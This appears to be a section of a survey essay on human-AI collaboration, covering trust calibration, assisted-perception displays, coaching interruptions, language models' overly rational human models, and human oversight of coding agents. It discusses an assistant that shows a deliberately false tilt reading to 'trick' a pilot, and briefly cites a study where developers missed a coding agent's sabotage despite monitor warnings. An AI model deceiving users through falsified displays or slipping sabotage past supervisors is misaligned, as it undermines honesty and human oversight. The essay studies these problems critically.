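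In this experiment, people lost more accuracy by trusting the AI too little than by trusting it too much. People using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. They switched to its answer in 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be correct. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than people had, probably because they could read Llama's reasoning and the rule could not. Telling people to trust AI more would therefore help those using GPT-4o but could harm those using Llama.

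Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and also failed to account for the overlap between those predictions and their own information. The researchers concluded that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

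### What to do about the overlap

One remedy Kong and colleagues propose is to train the AI on what people miss. In the table, the AI with three new signs is no more accurate by itself than the AI with three shared ones, but it makes the cook almost five points better. Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology study, similarly suggested in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy aiming for the AI tool that is best for humans, which may not be the most accurate one. A collaborator would therefore use its model of the human to estimate what the teammate has already taken into account, and prioritise what they have not.

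Kong and colleagues also suggest showing advice only when the person and the AI do best together. The advice would be withheld when the AI is weak and mostly repeats what people already know, and the AI would decide alone when it is strong enough. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) derive a related policy from experimental data. The AI decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the rest after seeing its predictions. People used the predictions too little, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. Showing them the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

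Not every team does so badly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) tested 23 expert quiz players who could choose when to use AI agents. It reports that the mixed teams did better than either the people or the AI agents alone. However, when a person and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was barely better than chance at showing which of them was right. This is a problem both for dividing up cases by confidence and for another remedy in MIT's announcement, which is to show radiologists how uncertain the AI is when they may be taking its agreement as confirmation. A designer would first have to check that the AI's confidence helps predict whether it is right in the cases where people need it.

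### Changing what the person sees

All these methods give people information and leave them to interpret it. If people reliably misread an instrument, a designer could instead change the reading. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, built an assistant that does this. If $b^R$ is the assistant's belief about the situation and $\hat b^H(o)$ is the belief it predicts the person will form after seeing $o$, the assistant shows

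$$\tilde o=\arg\min_{o}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b^R\,\Vert\,\hat b^H(o)\big)$$

The assistant picks the display that should bring the person's belief as close as possible to its own. Suppose someone landing a spacecraft perceives only 80% of any tilt the indicator shows. When the craft tilts by 8 degrees, the assistant sets the indicator to 10 degrees, and the person correctly believes that the tilt is 8.

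The assistant has to learn how each person misperceives things. After a practice round, it asks what they were trying to do, works out a nearly optimal way of doing that, and looks for the misperception that would best explain the difference between that and what they did. Asking about the goal removes one of the unknowns that make behaviour hard to interpret. The assistant still assumes that people act almost perfectly on what they believe, so it could mistake clumsy steering for poor eyesight.

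Twelve people tried the assistant in four tasks, and it found a different way to help in each:

| Task | What the assistant did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a handwritten digit, one row of pixels at a time | Showed the most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, compared with 71.7% for random rows |
| Driving with a delayed picture | Showed a prediction of the current picture | Stayed on the road more (p < 0.001) |
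| Finding a place from descriptions of nearby objects | Named objects that the person knew and that occurred in only one place | Reached it faster (p < 0.01) |
| Keeping a spacecraft level | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Less tilt (p < 0.05) |

In the spacecraft task, everyone flew without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues argue against this because performance jumped when the assistance began. They could not measure what people believed, so they do not know whether the display improved people's beliefs or helped in another way, such as by exaggerating the tilt so that people reacted sooner. In simulation, where they could read the user's beliefs directly, the assistance made those beliefs more accurate.

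### Is an exaggerated reading dishonest?

Reddy and colleagues write that they "trick" the person into the right belief. Someone could object that an instrument showing 10 degrees when the craft is at 8 is deceptive, whatever its designer intended.

The objection applies more to some of the four tasks than to others. Choosing which rows of pixels or which landmarks to show leaves things out, but everything the person sees is true. The driving assistant shows a predicted picture as if it came from the camera. If a child has run into the road during the delay, that picture may show an empty road. Only the tilt indicator shows a false value even though the assistant has the true one.

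A defender could reply that honesty is about the beliefs one tries to produce, and that the false reading leaves the pilot with a more accurate belief than the true one would. The pilot also still decides what to do. This reply works as long as the assistant's model of the pilot is right. If practice has taught the pilot to read the indicator correctly, a false reading of 10 makes them believe 10, and the assistant has created the error it was supposed to remove. The false reading would also mislead a co-pilot who doesn't share the pilot's bias. Reddy and colleagues say that adapting to the assistant tends to improve users' performance, but their study was too short to show what happens over months.

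The tasks also differ on the earlier test of whether an influence still works once the person understands it. The landmarks pass, since knowing why the assistant chose a landmark makes it no less useful. The tilt indicator may fail, because a pilot who learns that it exaggerates the tilt by a quarter may mentally correct for this and go back to underestimating the tilt.

A designer can often get the same benefit honestly. The indicator could swing further for each degree of tilt but carry a scale marked with the true values, so that a tilt of 8 degrees looks alarming and still reads "8". The driving display could label its picture as a prediction. Unlike the originals, these versions let people notice when the assistant is wrong. Nobody has yet shown that they would work as well, and a pilot in a hurry may look only at the needle.

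Model reconciliation raises a milder form of the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to be true according to the robot's own model, and point out that without this rule the planner could deceive people with explanations that contradict that model. Their short explanation for Fetch still leaves the person with a wrong idea of how the robot works. They defend this by comparing it to teaching Newton's physics before Einstein's in schools. The comparison holds if the person can ask for the rest of the explanation, as a pupil can.

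### When to interrupt

Accurate, well-chosen feedback can still come too late or too often. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI coach that watches a team and interrupts when its members seem to be following different plans. Each team had one person and one robot, who could see only part of the scene and could not talk to each other, while the coach could see all of it.

The coach first infers what each partner intends to do, using a model trained on recordings of 40 other people. If $\hat x$ stands for these intentions, $x^*$ for the best set of matching intentions and $g$ for the reward the team can expect in situation $s$, the coach interrupts when

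$$g(x^*\mid s)-g(\hat x\mid s)>c+\delta$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for an interruption and $\delta$ is a margin that keeps the coach from speaking up about minor issues. The rule resembles the earlier calculation for the salted water, except that the coach compares whole plans instead of considering the chance of one mistake.

In one task, the partners had to carry three boxes to a truck, and they could lift each box only together. Each time step saved was worth one point. Seo and colleagues set $c$ to 1 and $\delta$ to 5, so the coach spoke only if agreeing on a box would save more than six steps. The other task was a flood rescue with seven victims, some of whom the partners could reach only by working together. Because lives were at stake, interruptions carried no penalty, and the coach spoke if the expected gain was even a tenth of a victim saved.

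Thirty people worked with the coach and thirty without it. In the box task, coached teams scored 90.8 points after losing a point for every interruption, compared with 78.6 for uncoached teams (p < 0.001). This difference is equivalent to finishing in 59 steps instead of 71. In the flood, coached teams rescued an average of 6.1 victims, compared with 5.3 for uncoached teams (p < 0.01). The coach interrupted an average of 3.9 times in the box task and 2.3 times in the flood.

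These results show that the coaching helped, but they provide little evidence about whether the rule picks good moments to give advice. Seo and colleagues did not compare their coach with one that gave the same advice at fixed intervals or at the start. The coach also had information the participants could not see, so its advice might have helped them at almost any time.

The game also paused whenever the coach gave advice and resumed only when the person clicked a button. People could take as long as they liked to read, and each message counted as one step in the box task and none in the flood task. In a real flood, the water keeps rising while rescuers read. If reading a message took three steps instead of one, the same margin would require an expected saving of more than eight steps in the box task, and the coach should stay silent about some disagreements.

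People rated the coach 3.8 out of 5 in the box task and 3.3 in the flood, where they were less satisfied with its timing. One complained that a suggestion "came a bit late, causing me to waste a few moves". Some delay is hard to avoid, because the coach can detect that people's plans differ only after they start to go wrong. Suppose a coach multiplies the steps a correction would save by the probability that it is needed, and speaks only if the result is more than six. If it estimates a 60% chance that the partners are heading for different boxes, and correcting them now would save nine steps, the expected saving is 5.4 steps and it stays silent. Two steps later, the estimate has risen to 90% but a correction would save only seven steps. The expected saving is now 6.3, so the coach speaks, after the person has wasted two moves. Socratic treats its best guess as certain, so it speaks sooner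 but is more likely to correct people who were doing nothing wrong.

One way to deal with time pressure is to shorten messages. In Das and colleagues' drone study, the assistant that abbreviated alerts for expected problems had time to mention others. A driving assistant with a model of what the driver has noticed could also save time by not mentioning a cyclist the driver has already seen. Zhu and colleagues' simulated assistant gave reminders just before the choice that depended on them, so that the person had as little time as possible to forget.

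Designers must also choose whether to give advice on a decision before or after the person's own first judgement. Srivastava and colleagues had everyone answer first and see the AI's view afterwards, and Kong and colleagues analysed only cases in which people had answered in that order. Answering first gives people a reason to examine the evidence themselves, which may matter because Agarwal and colleagues found that people made less effort once they saw a confident prediction. But neither Srivastava's team nor Kong's compared this order with showing the AI's view first, and it is impractical when there is no time for a first judgement, such as when a driver is about to hit a cyclist.

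## Language-model agents and the people who supervise them

Socratic, the AI coach, has a human model built for two particular tasks. An agent based on a large language model usually has no separate human model, and its expectations about people come from the text and feedback in its training. Such an agent can take a short request and work through many steps to write a program or settle a customer's complaint. Its expectations about people matter more as it works alone for longer, because the person supervising it sees less of the work and depends more on what the agent reports.

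### Predicting what people choose

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five language models to predict how people choose between gambles. An example is a certain 5 dollars against an even chance of 10. They used 9,831 problems from an existing collection, each answered by at least 15 people. They then measured how closely the models' predictions followed people's real choices, and how closely they followed the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. These are the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

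| Model | With the higher average payoff | With people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The share of people who chose a gamble had a correlation of only 0.48 with whether that gamble had the higher average payoff. This measure exaggerates the gap a little, because shares that vary smoothly cannot have a correlation above about 0.87 with a yes-or-no variable, but most of the gap remains after allowing for this. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

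Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices for all four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it, but it also increased the average squared error for three of them. This is probably because the models gave the same answer every time when they reasoned, while people were divided. If 65% of people take a gamble, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.02 for a forecast of 50%. A collaborator deciding whether to warn someone needs to know that about a third of people would choose differently.

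Liu and colleagues also gave the models 47 choices that someone had made between sets of objects, and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. People tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves, and the model's inferences reflect the same assumption. Its account of someone's behaviour can therefore sound right to a human reader even when its predictions are wrong.

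### Newer models

Economists at HSE University and the University of Lausanne found the same tendency when language models played a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33, someone who expects the others to reason that way picks 22, and repeating this reasoning without limit leads to 0. If real players average 33, the winning number is 22, so a player who assumes everyone is perfectly logical and picks 0 loses. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost in this way by playing "too smart". The Daily Star reports that the economists reproduced 16 earlier experiments and that the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

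*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict how hard students would find exam questions. The models could not suppress their own knowledge to simulate a struggling student. Larger models gave estimates that were closer to one another but no closer to the students' results. Examples of students' work might have helped, but the models were given none.

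Some newer models follow the average payoff very closely when they gamble for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini took 83% of the gambles that were better than the safe option and 54% of those that were worse, while GPT-5.2 took 99% and 3%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that turning on a model's reasoning moved its choices towards standard economic theory, though the model still differed from both the theory and people in some respects, such as avoiding almost every gamble with unknown odds.

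Newer models are still irrational in some ways. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, offered 12 models, including GPT 5.4, a choice between standard and premium products. Describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than as routine, for example, made the average model more than twice as likely to choose the premium product. Such descriptions sway people too and, according to the theory that the study tests, they do so by making people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes, so the models may arrive at humanlike choices in a different way. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs.

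A model's own choices are only indirect evidence of how it predicts people will choose, because it could avoid a bad gamble and still predict that many people would take it. Liu and colleagues' finding still held in 2025 for guessing games and exam questions, but none of these newer studies repeats the original prediction task, so it is unknown whether the models of 2026 make the same mistake about gambles.

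The mistake can also enter an agent's training, because developers often have agents practise with language models that play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared these simulated users with real customers. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start, were always polite and helped the agent past its errors. Agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that in games where players choose how much to pay into a shared pot, people contributed less as the rounds went on, while models of every size kept their contributions steady or raised them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that researchers who train assistants with simulated users still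 consistently rely on role-playing models.

### Models trained on human choices

An alternative is to train a language model on people's choices in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks.

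Much smaller models can do this too. Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models on the same data in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. Training raised the probability that a model with 0.6 billion parameters typically gave to a person's actual choice from 48% to 59%. With suitable settings, a model of this size matched Centaur. On 18 experiments outside the training data, however, only three of the 14 did better than a model with 14 billion parameters that was not trained on human choices. All but one of the trained models were at a disadvantage because they were smaller, but the result suggests that most of what they learned applies to familiar tasks.

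Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when given their earlier ones, but two studies found further limits. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that when Centaur generated a whole run of choices by itself, it missed patterns that the tasks were designed to measure. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that neither Centaur nor the other models it tested consistently tracked people's answers after a moral scenario was reworded. A designer could use such a model to predict choices in a task it has seen, but would need data on developers to predict whether a tired developer will read a long list of code changes.

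### The out-of-the-loop problem

A cook who salts the water knows that it is salted. If a machine does the salting, the cook has to watch to find out, and the longer the machine works without trouble, the less reason there seems to be to watch. When it fails, the cook must take over with outdated knowledge of what has been done. Automation researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a related "irony of automation", in which an operator's skill and awareness decline as the system does more, leaving the operator least prepared when they have to step in.

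Updating a belief state requires the latest action and the latest observation. Developers have both when they change a program by hand, but when an agent makes the change, they have neither until they read what it did. Reading everything is rarely practical. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic of about 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single request. Reading that many words at an ordinary speed of 238 words a minute takes more than 13 minutes, or 40 minutes for someone running three agents.

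In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve used agents daily, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. Developers set limits on the agent and worked out a plan with it before it started, then watched it run and reviewed the result. Planning together helps the developer anticipate what will happen, but only if the agent keeps to the plan. Some developers relied on the plan to predict what the agent would do, so if the agent departed from it partway through, they could be left with a false belief about their own program.

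The developers also found the agents' code hard to review, and some took passing a test as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as supervision that aims to be efficient instead of perfect. The interviews record only what experienced users say they do, so they cannot measure how many mistakes those users miss.

### An experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked the AI's work more closely when the stakes were high, and less when they were short of time, uninterested or confident in the system. Some had decided to check less, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly".

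In the experiment that followed, 36 people who knew basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

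One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across the 71 usable results with a hidden defect, participants got this far:

| Step | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
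| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Most of those who failed had made some effort but checked the wrong thing. In five cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen, so they had perceived the problem without comprehending it.

Participants had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

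A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, and some defects were much easier to find than others, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

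The experiment shows that people miss many defects in an agent's code, but it does not show that the agent reduced their awareness, because nobody reviewed similar code written by themselves or a colleague. The tasks were also short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said that they would have checked more if the work had been serious.

### Can checking less be sensible?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents wear down the abilities their supervisors need. The same person has to use the agent, approve its actions, judge its results and foresee possible harm. After many requests for approval, supervisors stop reading what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Their skills also fade because they practise less. If developers use people's feedback to train the next agent, careless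 approval could teach it that poor work is acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues want agents to include displays that help supervisors regain awareness, and deliberate *friction*, meaning points where supervisors have to stop and think. They also want employers to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills.

The opposing view is that people check less because checking often isn't worth the time. In those cases, checking less is rational under Lieder and Griffiths's resource rationality. As with the robot's decision to interrupt a teammate, a check is worthwhile when $p\,d\,L>c$, where $p$ is the probability of a hidden defect, $d$ the probability that a check finds it, $L$ the time lost if the defect remains, and $c$ the time the check takes.

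Suppose one result in ten has a hidden defect, a five-minute check catches 40% of these defects, and a missed defect takes an hour to fix later. A check saves 2.4 minutes on average, less than the time it takes, so the developer should skip it. If a missed defect would shut down a shop's website and lose ten hours, the check saves 24 minutes on average, well over the five it takes, so the developer should make it. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed followed roughly this rule when they adjusted their checking to the stakes.

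However, a supervisor has to estimate $p$ from the defects they find. If one result in four is defective and they find 40% of the defects, they will see a defect in only one result in ten. They will then skip the five-minute check in the first example, although it would save six minutes. Their estimate will improve only when the missed defects cause trouble, which may be months later. A generic check takes time and reassures the supervisor, but its $d$ is close to zero.

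The rule also leaves out how checking affects a developer's later skill. If a developer stops practising and $d$ falls from 0.57, the value for advanced programmers, to 0.17, the value for beginners, each check saves less than a third as much time. It then makes sense to check even less, which further reduces practice. This is the strongest part of Mitchell and colleagues' case, but the evidence comes largely from other kinds of AI use and from self-reports. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their own coding skills were "getting rusty". Neither Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment nor Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews followed anyone's skills over time.

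A supervisor can reasonably delegate work to an agent without checking it closely if the work is easy to undo and its faults soon become obvious. This is much riskier when faults stay hidden, because the supervisor won't see them and will overestimate the agent's reliability.

### Keeping track of several agents

Developers increasingly run several agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who did about 45% of their coding this way, typically with three agents. They forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and sometimes discovered that one had been waiting for an answer while they watched another.

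ParallelPilot, which Long and colleagues built, has three parts. A planner looks for tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, and suggests which tasks can run at the same time. A logger stores each agent's work as a full log, a medium-length account and a one-line summary. A dashboard shows which agents are running, which have finished and which need an answer. For example, if an agent stops to ask whether to skip a faulty record, its card on the dashboard turns yellow and shows the question, and the developer can open that agent's window to reply.

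Sixteen developers tried matched sets of short tasks with and without the tool. They completed 63% more tasks per unit of time with it and supervised one more agent at the busiest moment. They reported that keeping track took less effort and that they were more aware of the situation, and 14 preferred the tool to their usual setup. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

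The dashboard shows when an agent has finished, but the developer still has to read the code to know whether it is correct. Completing 63% more tasks in the same time leaves about 39% less time for each. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A tool that helps people supervise more agents could therefore lead them to miss more defects, unless it also helps them review the work.

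Summaries save reading time, but a language model writes them and can repeat the agent's mistake. A summary of the billing program might say that it handles charges, refunds and cancellations, as the developer hoped. If the developer takes this as independent confirmation, they count the same evidence twice. ParallelPilot keeps the full record available, which reduces this risk only for developers who open it.

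### Fewer requests at better moments

An agent can also stop at checkpoints and wait for approval. In ParallelPilot's plans, for instance, an agent starts its next task only after the developer has confirmed the last one. It is hard to choose how often to stop. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times in a session, two of the actions are dangerous, and the developer has the patience to read only ten requests properly. If they pick those ten at random, they will read an average of 0.5 requests for dangerous actions. If the agent asks only about the ten riskiest actions, and each dangerous action has a 90% chance of being among them, the average rises to 1.8.

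That gain depends entirely on the agent's ability to recognise risk. If its ranking is no better than chance, the developer still reads only 0.5 dangerous requests, and the agent takes the other actions without asking anyone. A designer could start with a list of inherently risky actions, such as deleting files or spending money, and let the agent add others it judges risky.

If people's extra care fades after one successful task, a general warning at the start of the day will do little, so the agent should put the warning beside the change that needs attention. Even that warning may fail. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitoring system warned them about it.

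A more specific message might work better. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an agent should explain what a passed check does and doesn't establish, and list any untested requirements. For the billing program, it could say, "No test has combined a charge with a refund." They have not yet tested this idea with users.

To choose such a message, the agent needs a human model of its supervisor, and it has better data for building one than a kitchen robot does. It can record which files the developer opened, which tests they ran and which questions they asked. Signals from the body are less useful. In the experiment, neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably showed who would find a defect, but people who fixed one had spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading. The agent could instead use a language model to estimate what the developer has noticed,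 as Kolb and Feigh did with GPT-4 in the cooking game. But an estimate based on rational behaviour may credit the developer with testing a refund just because a sensible developer would have, so the agent should first check its records for that test.
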